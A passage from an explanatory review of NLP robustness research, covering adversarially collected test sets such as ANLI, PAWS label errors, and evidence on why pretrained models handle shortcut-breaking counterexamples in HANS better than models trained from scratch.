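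The PAWS-QQP pairs are also more varied than those in HANS. HANS comes from 30 templates, so a model can pass it by learning a small set of constructions. PAWS-QQP is built from questions people asked on Quora, and the difference in meaning can depend on a small detail in a long question. In one pair, the first question is what is classy if you're poor but trashy if you're rich, and the second swaps "rich" and "poor". This variety may also be why models learn PAWS pairs much more slowly than HANS pairs in training.

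People don't seem to find PAWS harder than HANS. Individual judges agreed with the majority on 92.0% of the Quora pairs, even before Zhang and colleagues removed the disputed ones, and took about 24 seconds per judgment. Online workers averaged 76% accuracy on HANS. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that length alone doesn't make PAWS pairs difficult for people.

### How many labels are wrong?

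In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) looked for labelling errors in a sample of 160 PAWS pairs. The 44.3% share of paraphrases suggests that the sample came from PAWS-Wiki. Four large language models labelled the pairs, and their combined answer differed from the official label on 36. Two experts then judged those 36 pairs without seeing either answer. They agreed with the models on 10, which means that 6.2% of the sample was mislabelled. The estimated lower bound on the error rate for the whole dataset is 3.0%. The experts did not recheck the pairs on which the models agreed with the official label, so any errors there were not counted.

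Label noise on this scale can't explain why BERT classified nine in ten non-paraphrases as paraphrases. It matters more for models that score above 90% on PAWS-Wiki, because wrong labels could account for a large part of their errors.

Some labels are also debatable, partly because swapping words can produce unnatural sentences. Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024), in *PARAPHRASUS*, discuss the pair "In 1923, there were 568 wz.1902 guns in the Polish inventory" and "In 1923, 568 Polish guns were in the inventory of wz. 1902". PAWS labels it a non-paraphrase. Llama 3 classified it as a paraphrase under three different prompts, and Michail and colleagues suspect that this was correct, since the wz.1902 is a type of Polish gun. But the PAWS label is defensible because the second sentence, read literally, describes an inventory belonging to the gun.

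### Paraphrases with different wording

A model could do well on the non-paraphrases in PAWS by treating shared words as evidence against a paraphrase, without getting any better at recognising the same meaning in different words. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (Nighojkar and Licato, 2021) introduces a task that tests whether models miss paraphrases that use different words. It counts two sentences as paraphrases if each entails the other, which ties the task to NLI.

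Online workers received a sentence and had to write another with the same meaning but as different a structure as possible. A large RoBERTa trained on several NLI datasets checked for entailment in both directions. BLEURT, a network fine-tuned on human ratings of sentence similarity, scored how alike the two sentences were, usually between −2.2 and 1.1. The payment in dollars was

$$\text{reward} = \frac{m}{(1+e^{5b})^{2}},$$

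where m is 1 if RoBERTa found entailment both ways and 0 otherwise, and b is the BLEURT score. A valid paraphrase with b = 0 earned 25 cents, and one with b above 0.5 earned nothing. The workers made 5,007 attempts, of which 53.1% passed.

Another RoBERTa model, a smaller one trained on pairs of tweets, then had to distinguish the mutually entailing pairs from the rest. Nighojkar and Licato scored it by the correlation between its predictions and the labels, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.22 on the new pairs, which they describe as barely better than random. But it scored only about 0.35 on an ordinary set of news paraphrases, so the model was already weak, and the new pairs lowered its score by about a third.

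The set also matches its purpose less closely than PAWS does. A low BLEURT score doesn't guarantee different words. The pair "Treatment successful." and "The treatment was succesful." (the worker's misspelling) scored −0.871, worth about 97 cents under the payment formula. Some labels are also wrong because a model assigned them. For example, RoBERTa labeled "Break a leg!" and "Fracture a leg!" as entailing each other. Nighojkar and Licato report no separate accuracy for the true paraphrases, so their results don't show that the smaller RoBERTa failed by rejecting paraphrases with unfamiliar wording.

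## What do test pairs written by people to fool a model reveal?

Pairs written to fool a model show that untrained people can find its mistakes within minutes, even when it scores above 90% on ordinary tests. They rarely show why the model makes those mistakes because, unlike the pairs in HANS and PAWS, they target no particular shortcut. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built the best-known set of this kind, Adversarial NLI (ANLI), by paying online workers to write any hypothesis that would make a model fail.

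### How workers wrote and checked the pairs

A worker receives a target label and a passage that serves as the premise. The worker writes a hypothesis that fits the label and immediately sees the model's probability for each of the three labels. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 times in later rounds. In one case, the premise described Eduard Schulte, a German industrialist, as among the first to warn the Allies of the Holocaust, and the target label was "contradiction". The worker wrote that Schulte was the only person to warn them, and the model predicted "neutral".

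When the model disagrees with the writer, the writer may be wrong, so two other workers check the pair and a third breaks ties. In rounds 2 and 3, the model disagreed with the writer on about 17% of pairs, but the checkers confirmed only about half of these as model errors. The test sets contain only confirmed errors, while the training sets also include pairs the model got right. The published rates imply that only about 6% of the training pairs are confirmed errors.

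| Round | Model attacked | Source of contexts | Training pairs | Test pairs | Confirmed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Larger BERT, trained on SNLI and MNLI | Wikipedia | 16,946 | 1,000 | 18.3% |
| 2 | Larger RoBERTa, trained on SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and round 1 | Wikipedia | 45,460 | 1,000 | 8.1% |
| 3 | Larger RoBERTa, trained on all of these and round 2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, how-to guides | 100,459 | 1,200 | 8.6% |

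FEVER is a fact-checking dataset converted to NLI. In rounds 2 and 3, workers tried to fool several copies of RoBERTa that differed only in their random starting point, and a program picked one copy for each attempt. The average number of attempts per context rose from 3.4 in round 1 to 6.4 in the later rounds. On Wikipedia contexts alone, the rate of confirmed errors fell to 6.9% in round 3. The models became harder to fool, although the switch from BERT to RoBERTa may explain much of the drop in errors after round 1.

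### Accuracy before and after training on the pairs

The test sets have equal numbers of each label, so random guessing would score 33%. No one wrote pairs to fool XLNet, a third pretrained model. An asterisk marks a model's score on the round written to fool it.

| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI, MNLI | 0.0* | 28.9 | 28.8 | 91.3 | 86.7 |
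| BERT | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, all rounds | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| XLNet | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, all rounds | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 91.8 | 89.6 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 92.6 | 90.8 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, round 1 | 68.7 | 19.3* | 22.0 | 92.8 | 90.9 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4* | 92.9 | 91.0 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, all rounds | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 | 91.0 |

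BERT scores zero here because the set holds only pairs that this copy of BERT got wrong, so the score is not evidence of a shortcut, as a score near zero on the counterexamples in HANS would be. RoBERTa's scores of 19.3% and 20.4% are more informative because each pair had to fool only one copy of RoBERTa, and the other copies could have got it right. The other copies mostly got the pairs wrong too, which suggests that the copies share weaknesses.

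Training on the collected pairs raises accuracy on all three rounds, and not just because it adds data. When Nie and colleagues replaced part of SNLI and MNLI with ANLI pairs and kept the total size fixed, RoBERTa's accuracy on held-out round 2 pairs rose from 24.8% to 42.4%, while its accuracy on SNLI and MNLI barely changed. In the paper's own tests, RoBERTa scored 90.8% on MNLI without the collected pairs and 91.0% with them. The paper presents the pairs as improving the best published scores on ordinary tests, but it compares the 91.0% with the 90.2% originally reported for RoBERTa.

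The gains depend heavily on training on pairs from the same round. BERT is a good test of this because nobody wrote round 3 pairs to fool it. Adding pairs from rounds 1 and 2 to its training data raised its round 3 accuracy only from 28.8% to 33.4%, which is chance level. Adding round 3's own training pairs raised it to 46.1%.

Some of this improvement may come from new annotation artefacts. A RoBERTa model trained on all the data, but given only the hypotheses, scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3, about two points below the RoBERTa model that was also given the contexts. Nie and colleagues conclude that the test sets are extremely difficult, but a model could also make most of its gain on these two rounds without using the context. In round 1, the context clearly helped, with RoBERTa scoring 73.8% with it and 49.7% without it.

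Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, nevertheless found that ANLI offers fewer surface cues than MNLI. When they deleted every noun from the test pairs, a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI kept 72% of its above-chance accuracy on MNLI, while the RoBERTa model that Nie and colleagues had trained on ANLI kept only 24% on ANLI. ANLI's hypotheses could still contain cues, since some of those cues may be nouns.

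Nie and colleagues also used the stress tests by Naik, Ravichander and colleagues. Adding ANLI to the training data raised RoBERTa's score on numerical reasoning, which many ANLI pairs require, from 62.1% to 80.6%. Its score on the word-overlap test fell from 67.9% to 67.4%, even though the paper lists word overlap among the tests that benefit most.

### Which kinds of reasoning cause the errors?

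For *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020), a linguist labelled all 3,200 pairs in ANLI's development sets with the kinds of reasoning needed to reach the correct answer. A pair could have several labels. A second expert labelled 200 of the pairs and agreed with the linguist on 92% of the decisions about the broad categories.

| Reasoning needed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
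|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical: quantities, dates, ages | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Basic: negation, comparison, "and" and "or", related words | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Reference: who or what a name or pronoun stands for | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |
| Tricky: word order, implied meaning, wordplay | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
| Outside knowledge: facts, plausibility | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |

The fall in numerical pairs looks like a weakness that training repaired, and Williams and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the small drop in round 2. The larger drop in round 3 seems to come from the new texts. Wikipedia articles are full of dates, and 39.7% of all the Wikipedia pairs are numerical, compared with 3.5% of the fiction pairs. Wikipedia supplied all 2,000 development pairs in rounds 1 and 2 and 200 of those in round 3. For the total to reach 39.7%, the numerical share x of those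 200 must satisfy

$$\frac{408 + 385 + 200x}{2200} = 0.397, \qquad x \approx 0.40.$$

So when workers wrote about Wikipedia passages, the share of successful attacks that used numbers hardly changed over the three rounds.

These percentages also can't show which kinds of reasoning the models are worst at. The linguist labelled only pairs that had fooled a model, so we can't compare them with the pairs the model got right. If 60% of those also needed outside knowledge, outside knowledge wouldn't be a special weakness. The probabilities models gave to the correct label are a better guide, and by that measure Williams and colleagues found reference the hardest category overall. But the differences are modest. The RoBERTa from round 3 gave the correct label an average probability of 0.41 on reference pairs and 0.52 on numerical ones.

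Failures on ANLI are much harder to interpret than failures on a template set. In HANS, BERT's answers to matching passive pairs, one entailed and one not, made its error clear, but ANLI pairs have no such match. For example, one ANLI context describes the 2004 horror film *Toolbox Murders*, a remake of a 1978 film with the same name. The hypothesis, written in 2019, is "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old", and the correct label is entailment. The model labeled it a contradiction. It may have lacked information about the current year, subtracted incorrectly, or failed to connect the title to both films. It could also have used a shortcut, such as treating two different ages as a contradiction. Distinguishing these explanations would require further pairs that change one thing at a time.

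### Is it fair to test other models on these pairs?

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that finding examples on which current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful test. Their main worry is that such a test rewards models for being different from the attacked one, whether or not they are better. Suppose that model A was attacked and the test keeps only its errors. Another model B then scores

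$$1 - \frac{P(\text{A and B both wrong})}{P(\text{A wrong})}.$$

If both models are wrong on 10% of all pairs and their errors are independent, A scores 0% and B scores 90%, although they are equally accurate overall. Pairs that only B gets wrong never enter the test. A developer could exploit this by pretraining a model on different text, so that it makes different mistakes. Bowman and Dahl also warn that the selection can remove whole areas of language that the attacked model handles well but that a full test of the skill should include.

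Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, looked for these effects in 18 models. Most of their evidence concerns automatic filtering of existing test sets, including SNLI and MNLI. They trained simple classifiers on one model's internal vectors and removed the test examples that these classifiers usually got right. Filtering with stronger models produced harder tests, but the models' ranking changed depending on which model was used for filtering, and nearly all models dropped in rank on a test filtered with their own pretrained version. Human annotators had also agreed less on the remaining examples.

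It is less clear whether ANLI has the same problems. On rounds 2 and 3, Phang and colleagues found that most models scored at chance and the larger RoBERTa well below it, but they caution that ANLI's pairs were written to fool only two kinds of model. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) report scores in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* that help estimate the size of the effect. They trained the larger RoBERTa and two sizes of DeBERTa, a newer model of the same type, on SNLI.

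| Model | SNLI | Round 1 (attacked BERT) | Round 2 (attacked RoBERTa) | Round 3 (attacked RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger RoBERTa | 92.6 | 42.9 | 29.4 | 28.3 |
| Smaller DeBERTa | 92.6 | 40.3 | 34.1 | 31.8 |
| Larger DeBERTa | 93.1 | 53.2 | 41.5 | 37.1 |

RoBERTa scores 2.6 points higher than the smaller DeBERTa on round 1, but 4.7 and 3.5 points lower on the two later rounds, which people wrote to fool RoBERTa. Being the target therefore seems to have lowered its score by about 6 or 7 points relative to DeBERTa's, enough to reverse a ranking. But the later rounds are also harder for both DeBERTa models and for the large generative models in the same study, so much of the difficulty isn't specific to RoBERTa.

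Wrong labels are a smaller problem in ANLI than in the filtered sets, and there are too few of them to explain a score of 20%. The linguist working with Williams and colleagues disagreed with the official label on 2% to 3% of the development pairs and found more than one label defensible on about another 3%. Some labels are also out of date, such as one that depends on the two *Toolbox Murders* films being 41 and 15 years old, which was true only in 2019.

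Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) defend the method in *Dynabench*, arguing that the worst case matters more than the average when a system deals with people in critical settings. Dynabench is a website for collecting such pairs continuously. In its fourth NLI round, people wrote pairs to fool two different model architectures at once, so that the pairs would be less closely tied to one model. Kiela and colleagues also propose measuring models differently, by how often people manage to fool each new one.

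That measure answers the objection better than the worst-case argument does. Pairs that fooled RoBERTa in 2019 don't include the worst cases for a later model, so writers have to look for those by attacking the later model directly. Bowman and Dahl themselves support occasional contests that compare how hard several systems are to fool, alongside ordinary test sets that experts have improved. The results would still depend on the writers' skill and the texts they receive.

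### Do such examples make better training data?

Examples written to expose a model's weaknesses might teach it more than ordinary examples do. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, using a randomised experiment on a related task, answering questions by selecting words from a passage. They randomly assigned 741 people to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool ELECTRA, or questions without a model. All groups drew on the same pool of Wikipedia passages and earned the same base pay, with a bonus of 15 cents for each question that fooled a model.

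Kaushik and colleagues built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each from the BERT group and the ordinary group. One held only questions that had fooled BERT, another a random selection of questions written to fool it, and the third ordinary questions. The table gives unweighted averages of the resulting exact-match scores, the percentage of answers that match the official one word for word.

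| Model and training questions | Three test sets written to fool models | Twelve outside datasets |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 17.7 | 33.2 |
| BERT, written to fool | 19.5 | 30.2 |
| BERT, fooled BERT | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 24.3 | 43.9 |
| RoBERTa, written to fool | 33.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa, fooled BERT | 32.8 | 38.0 |

Training on questions written to fool a model made RoBERTa much better at other questions of that kind, but slightly worse on the outside datasets. Keeping only the questions that succeeded in fooling the model made both models clearly worse on the outside datasets. Adding the 23,100 questions used to train the original BERT narrowed RoBERTa's gap between training on ordinary questions and training on the random selection to less than a point. DROP, one of the twelve outside datasets, was also collected by having people fool a model. RoBERTa did better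 on DROP when trained on the questions that had fooled BERT (34.1 against 24.4).

One possible reason is that writers moved away from topics BERT handled well. In equally large samples, 148 questions in the ordinary set began with "when", compared with 50 in the set that fooled BERT, probably because BERT was good at dates. Bowman and Dahl warned about this loss of coverage. Faulty questions may also have contributed. Other workers checked only about 20% of the questions, and a question with a wrong official answer is especially likely to count as having fooled the model.

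In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) suspected that one round of data collection was too few. They returned to NLI and ran 20 rounds with three groups of workers. One group tried to fool a RoBERTa model that was retrained after every round, another tried to fool a RoBERTa model that never changed, and the third wrote without a model. Each group wrote 550 hypotheses per round, and other workers checked all of them. The test set contained about 1,000 hypotheses that NLI researchers wrote without a model.

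Training on ordinary pairs gave the highest accuracy after the first four rounds. By round 20, the model trained on pairs written against the changing RoBERTa made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary pairs. Pairs written against the unchanging RoBERTa also gave better results than ordinary ones, so retraining the target model explains only part of the advantage. However, Wallace and colleagues used the same ten paragraphs as premises for all the training and test pairs. Their result shows that the model handled more of what one can ask about a familiar text, whereas Kaushik and colleagues used outside datasets to measure accuracy on new texts.

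## Why do pretrained models do better than models trained from scratch?

The best-supported explanation is that pretrained models learn more from the few counterexamples in their training data. Most of the evidence comes from Tu and colleagues, who compared pretrained models with a BERT model without pretraining, then removed counterexamples from the training data. Pretraining helped a lot on HANS but hardly at all on PAWS. It is less certain which training examples the models learned from.

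### New kinds of text

Pretrained models are also more robust to ordinary changes in the source of the text. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained models on one kind of text and tested them on another. The older networks included an LSTM, which reads words in order, and a ConvNet, which looks at short runs of words. Each cell below gives the score on the original kind of text, then the score on the new kind. The first two rows give the correlation between a model's ratings of sentence similarity and people's (100 is perfect), and the others give accuracy.

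| Training text → new text | LSTM | ConvNet | Smaller BERT | Larger RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity: photo captions → video captions | 75.7 → 38.3 | 81.8 → 62.0 | 91.8 → 89.5 | 94.2 → 94.3 |
| Similarity: headlines → news sentences | 66.2 → −1.9 | 67.4 → 9.8 | 87.0 → 69.9 | 91.3 → 75.5 |
| Film reviews: long, by amateurs → short, by experts | 89.9 → 63.7 | 91.0 → 83.0 | 91.8 → 87.6 | 94.3 → 91.0 |
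| MNLI: telephone calls → letters | – | – | 81.4 → 82.3 | 89.6 → 90.0 |

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the variety of the pretraining text and the pretraining task itself may matter, but they leave the cause open. Higher initial accuracy doesn't explain the difference. On the long film reviews, the ConvNet and BERT started less than a point apart, but the ConvNet lost 8 points on the short reviews and BERT lost about 4. The amount of text doesn't explain it either. The older networks used pretrained word vectors, and one set of these, GloVe, was learned from about 840 billion tokens of raw text, compared with roughly 3 billion for BERT. However, the older networks had no pretraining in how to combine words. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that larger versions of BERT lost as much as smaller ones.

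The MNLI row provides little evidence about pretraining because it has no older network for comparison. ESIM, which had no pretraining beyond word vectors, also lost almost no accuracy on MNLI's mismatched test. Accuracy can also drop because the new test is harder. On a set of questions about news articles, a BERT trained on CNN lost 6.6 points when tested on the Daily Mail, but a BERT trained on the Daily Mail gained 3.6 points when tested on CNN.

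Pretrained models may lose this advantage when the data is noisy. *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral, 2022) compared ten models and found the pretrained ones less robust than traditional ones after exposure to such data.

### Large gains on HANS, almost none on PAWS

A shortcut can work just as well after a change of topic or style, so these results don't show how pretraining affects accuracy on counterexamples. Tu and colleagues tested this directly. They fine-tuned each model on MNLI or QQP for 20 epochs (passes through the training data), kept the version with the best in-distribution accuracy, and averaged the results over five random starting points. Their BERT without pretraining has the smaller BERT's architecture but started from random weights. The ESIM figures come from earlier papers. All figures are percentages, with the standard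 deviation between runs included where it matters.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS-QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 ± 0.2 | 83.0 | 40.6 ± 1.9 |
| ESIM | 78.1 | 49.1 | 85.3 | 38.9 |
| Smaller BERT | 84.5 | 62.5 ± 3.4 | 90.8 | 36.1 ± 0.8 |
| Larger BERT | 86.2 | 71.4 ± 0.6 | 91.3 | 40.1 ± 1.8 |
| Smaller RoBERTa | 87.4 | 74.1 ± 0.9 | 91.5 | 42.6 ± 1.9 |
| Larger RoBERTa | 89.1 | 77.1 ± 1.6 | 89.0 | 39.5 ± 4.8 |

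On HANS, the two networks without pretraining scored about 50%, which is what a model would score by always answering "entailment". The pretrained models scored 12 to 27 points higher. *Looking at the Overlooked* (Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar, 2022) reports similar scores for the smaller BERT and RoBERTa (63.9% and 73.3%), and both models got 98.5% of the entailed pairs right. If that holds for all four pretrained models in the table, their accuracy on the counterexamples was about 26%, 44%, 50% and 56%.

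The BERT without pretraining is an imperfect control because it was worse at inference in general, not just on counterexamples. It scored only 67.9% on MNLI. But better inference alone doesn't seem to raise HANS scores, since ESIM beat this BERT by ten points on MNLI and did no better on HANS.

Tu and colleagues attribute RoBERTa's lead over BERT to its larger pretraining text, but its different training recipe may deserve part of the credit.

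On PAWS-QQP, pretraining brought no clear benefit. All scores were between 36% and 43%, and such small differences may reflect only how often a model answers "not a paraphrase".

### A few hundred counterexamples

Tu and colleagues explain both results by the counterexamples already in the training sets. In MNLI they found 727 pairs, about 0.2% of the total, in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise but the correct label is not "entailment". In QQP they found 247 pairs, about 0.07%, that have identical words but are not paraphrases. They propose that only pretrained models can learn from such a small minority, and that the pairs in PAWS are too hard to learn from the few examples in QQP.

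McCoy and colleagues counted only 261 such pairs in MNLI, while Tu and colleagues found 727 in the full set of 392,702 pairs. The difference probably comes from how the two teams' programs split text into words and treated punctuation and capitals, and possibly from whether they counted neutral pairs. The count is clearly sensitive to such choices, since Rajaee and colleagues found 782 in a selection of about 66,000 MNLI pairs.

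Some of these pairs are also weak evidence against the shortcut, because a model could get 133 of the 261 right with a rule about negation. If the same share applied to the 727, only about 360 pairs, fewer than one in a thousand, would clearly contradict the overlap shortcut. One clear example has the premise "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

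If models learn from these pairs, they should do best on the parts of HANS that have the most counterparts in MNLI. The counts by McCoy and colleagues allow a rough check. In 72 of their 261 pairs, the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise, and in 58 of those 72, the run is also a complete grammatical unit. Subtracting the overlapping counts gives a separate count for each of the three parts of HANS. The accuracies come from Tu and colleagues and cover entailed and non-entailed pairs together.

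| Part of HANS | Counterexamples in MNLI | Smaller BERT | Smaller RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 189 | 75.8% | 88.5% |
| Constituent | 58 | 59.1% | 70.0% |
| Subsequence | 14 | 52.7% | 63.9% |

The explanation predicts this order, but three categories that also differ in difficulty are weak evidence. RoBERTa's lead over BERT fits the explanation less well. Tu and colleagues describe the lead as mainly a gain on lexical overlap, but it is 11 to 13 points in every row. If RoBERTa's only advantage were learning more from counterexamples, its lead should be small on subsequence pairs, because MNLI contains almost no counterexamples of that type.

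### Removing the counterexamples

A more direct test is to remove the counterexamples from the training data. Tu and colleagues ranked MNLI's non-entailed pairs by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise, then removed pairs starting with the highest share. HANS accuracy fell as they removed more. With 6.4% of the training data removed, most pretrained models scored close to 50%, no better than models without pretraining. The larger RoBERTa did slightly better. Removing the same number of random pairs left HANS accuracy unchanged.

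This is good evidence that pretraining alone doesn't protect a model from the shortcut. But 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, and only 727 of them, or 3%, are strict counterexamples. In the other 97%, the hypothesis has at least one word that isn't in the premise. A typical pair has a premise about two men in wheelchairs reaching for a basketball and a hypothesis about two women doing the same. A model can learn from such pairs that a small change can break an entailment, but this is different from learning about word order. The strict counterexamples come first in the sorted list, so they were all gone once the first 0.2% of MNLI had been removed. Any further fall in accuracy must have come from losing the other pairs.

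The removal also makes the shortcut more accurate on the remaining training data, so a model might follow it more closely even if it had never learned anything from the missing pairs. Random removal doesn't control for this, because it leaves the link between overlap and label unchanged. It also takes pairs of all three labels, whereas the main removal takes only non-entailed pairs and raises the share of entailed pairs from roughly 33% to 36%. That shift seems too small to explain the result, but removing random non-entailed pairs would have settled whether it does. It would also be useful to compare removing only the 727 strict counterexamples with removing only the pairs just below them in the list.

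Tu and colleagues ran a similar test on QQP. When they removed 228 non-paraphrases with complete overlap while training on several datasets at once, accuracy on PAWS-QQP fell from 45.9% to 38.2%. Removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%. A few hundred pairs can therefore matter, although the model may just have gone back to answering "paraphrase" more often.

Rajaee and colleagues came to a different conclusion about MNLI. They trained models on the whole dataset, then for a few more epochs on about 66,000 pairs that a simple bag-of-words model had never learned or had learned and then forgotten. This second stage greatly improved accuracy on the counterexamples in HANS. They then repeated the second stage without the high-overlap pairs.

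| Second-stage training data | BERT, non-entailed HANS pairs | RoBERTa, non-entailed HANS pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3% | 48.2% |
| All 66,000 pairs | 55.9% | 69.7% |
| Without 782 non-entailed pairs with full overlap | 50.3% | 66.1% |
| Without 6,350 non-entailed pairs with at least 80% overlap | 51.1% | 60.8% |

They conclude that counterexamples aren't the main cause of the improvement. That seems right for BERT, which kept about 80% of its gain even after the larger removal, but RoBERTa kept only 59%. Both models had also seen every counterexample in the first stage, so the experiment can't show that models improve without them, only that other pairs help too. One reason may be that the second stage makes a model less likely to answer "entailment" in general, which would fit the drop in BERT's accuracy on the entailed HANS pairs from 98.5% to 91.8%.

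### How many examples do HANS and PAWS need?

To find out why pretraining helped so little on PAWS, Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models separately on 11,990 training pairs from PAWS-QQP and the same number from HANS. Every model soon reached 100% accuracy on HANS. On PAWS-QQP, accuracy rose slowly, to only about 90% with the full training set. If nearly 12,000 PAWS pairs are barely enough, a model is unlikely to learn much from 247 similar pairs scattered among 364,000 others.

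The comparison probably makes HANS look easier than it is, because a model could reach 100% just by learning the templates. The counterexamples in MNLI come from ordinary text and rarely look like HANS pairs, so learning to pass HANS from them must be harder than the curve suggests.

Results on natural text support the same conclusion. Rajaee and colleagues tested MNLI-trained models on all of SNLI, grouping the pairs by word overlap. On non-entailed pairs with full overlap, BERT scored 13.3% and RoBERTa 17.6%. This gap of about 4 points is much smaller than the 19-point gap the same study found on the non-entailed half of HANS. Mislabelled pairs may lower both scores, since full overlap is rare among SNLI's non-entailed pairs and a few careless labels could make up much of the group. When the hypothesis contained a little new material (an overlap of 80% to just under 100%), BERT scored 83.0%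 and RoBERTa 92.7%. The shortcut therefore seems close to "no new words means entailment" rather than a general preference for high overlap.

### Longer fine-tuning and when to stop

Models appear to learn the shortcut first and the exceptions later. Rajaee and colleagues tested BERT before any fine-tuning by having it fill in a blank between a premise and a hypothesis, counting "yes" as entailment, "maybe" as neutral and "no" as contradiction. It was right on 57.5% of entailed HANS pairs and 53.1% of the others. After fine-tuning on 32 examples, it was right on 98.3% of entailed pairs and 3.3% of the others. With 512 examples, the figures were 100% and 0.1%.

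The first result doesn't prove that pretraining leaves BERT unbiased, because it scored only 42.0% on MNLI and could hardly do the task. The later results show that a little fine-tuning is enough to create the bias. A random sample of that size would contain only about one to three of MNLI's 727 counterexamples. Choosing samples with an even spread of word overlap helped somewhat, but the results varied widely from run to run. With 512 examples, accuracy on the non-entailed pairs averaged 15.8%, with a standard deviation of 16.5 points.

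When Tu and colleagues trained BERT on all of MNLI, its ordinary accuracy levelled off after about three epochs, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until around the tenth. The same happened with QQP and PAWS-QQP. Within MNLI itself, training loss on non-entailed pairs with at least 80% overlap took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. Accuracy on held-out pairs of this kind levelled off around epoch 10, compared with about epoch 5 for all pairs.

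The way training works suggests a reason. A model adjusts its weights to lower the average loss over all training pairs. If counterexamples make up a share m of the pairs, that average is

$$L = (1-m)\,L_{\text{other}} + m\,L_{\text{counter}}.$$

Suppose m is 0.002, the loss on counterexamples is 4 and the loss on the other pairs is 0.5. The counterexamples then contribute only 1.6% of the total loss, so fitting them would barely reduce it. Once the loss on the other pairs has fallen to 0.01, they contribute 44%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a rare pattern can start to matter long after a model has learned the common ones.

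Longer training doesn't always have this effect. Rajaee and colleagues compared 3 epochs with 20, using three random starting points. BERT's overall HANS score rose only from 63.9% to 65.8%, about the size of the variation between runs, and RoBERTa's went from 73.3% to 73.0%. After 3 epochs, their BERT also scored higher than the 62.5% Tu and colleagues report after 20. So the improvement over the 53.8% Tu and colleagues cite from earlier work may be due as much to other training settings as to the extra epochs. The learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the weights, could explain part of the disagreement. Many training programs lower it gradually towards the end of a run, so the weights are still changing in larger steps three epochs into a 20-epoch run than at the end of a 3-epoch run.

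Even so, the results expose a problem with the common practice of stopping training when accuracy on held-out in-distribution examples no longer improves. MNLI's development sets have just under 10,000 pairs each. If 0.2% of those are counterexamples, each set contains fewer than 20. A model that went from getting all of them wrong to getting all of them right would gain 0.2 points in accuracy, which is about how much runs with identical settings differ.

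Tu and colleagues conclude that robustness needs its own criterion for choosing a model. They kept the version with the best in-distribution accuracy in their experiments, so they may have missed versions that did better on HANS. A developer could separately track accuracy on held-out pairs with high word overlap and a non-entailment label, but this works only for a shortcut that the developer already knows about. Choosing the version with the best HANS score would also work, but HANS would then no longer be an independent test of that model.

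### Did larger and better-pretrained models keep improving?

Better pretraining kept improving results, often more than increasing model size did. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned 19 models on eight language tasks and tested them on other datasets for the same tasks. Every model did worse on the new data, losing a fifth of its original score on average. The best model, ELECTRA-large, fell from 89.2 to 74.6. Human scores fell from 87.1 to 81.3 among people who had seen only instructions and a few examples from the original datasets, although the human figures for three of the tasks are provisional.

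| Model | Parameters (millions) | Original tests | New datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller BERT | 109 | 82.1 | 64.1 |
| Larger BERT | 335 | 83.3 | 65.8 |
| Larger RoBERTa | 355 | 87.8 | 71.6 |
| Smallest ELECTRA | 13 | 81.5 | 65.1 |
| Larger ELECTRA | 334 | 89.2 | 74.6 |

Tripling BERT's size added 1.7 points on the new datasets. Replacing the larger BERT with a RoBERTa of about the same size added 5.8 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than size, but RoBERTa has BERT's architecture, so this gain must come from its pretraining. The smallest ELECTRA has an eighth as many parameters as the smaller BERT but did slightly better.

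On the challenge sets themselves, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters. These are the best scores among models with at least 85% in-distribution accuracy:

| Challenge set | Best score |
|---|---|
| Pairs by Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (one word replaced) | 97.9% |
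| HANS, lexical overlap | 98.9% |
| HANS, constituent | 71.2% |
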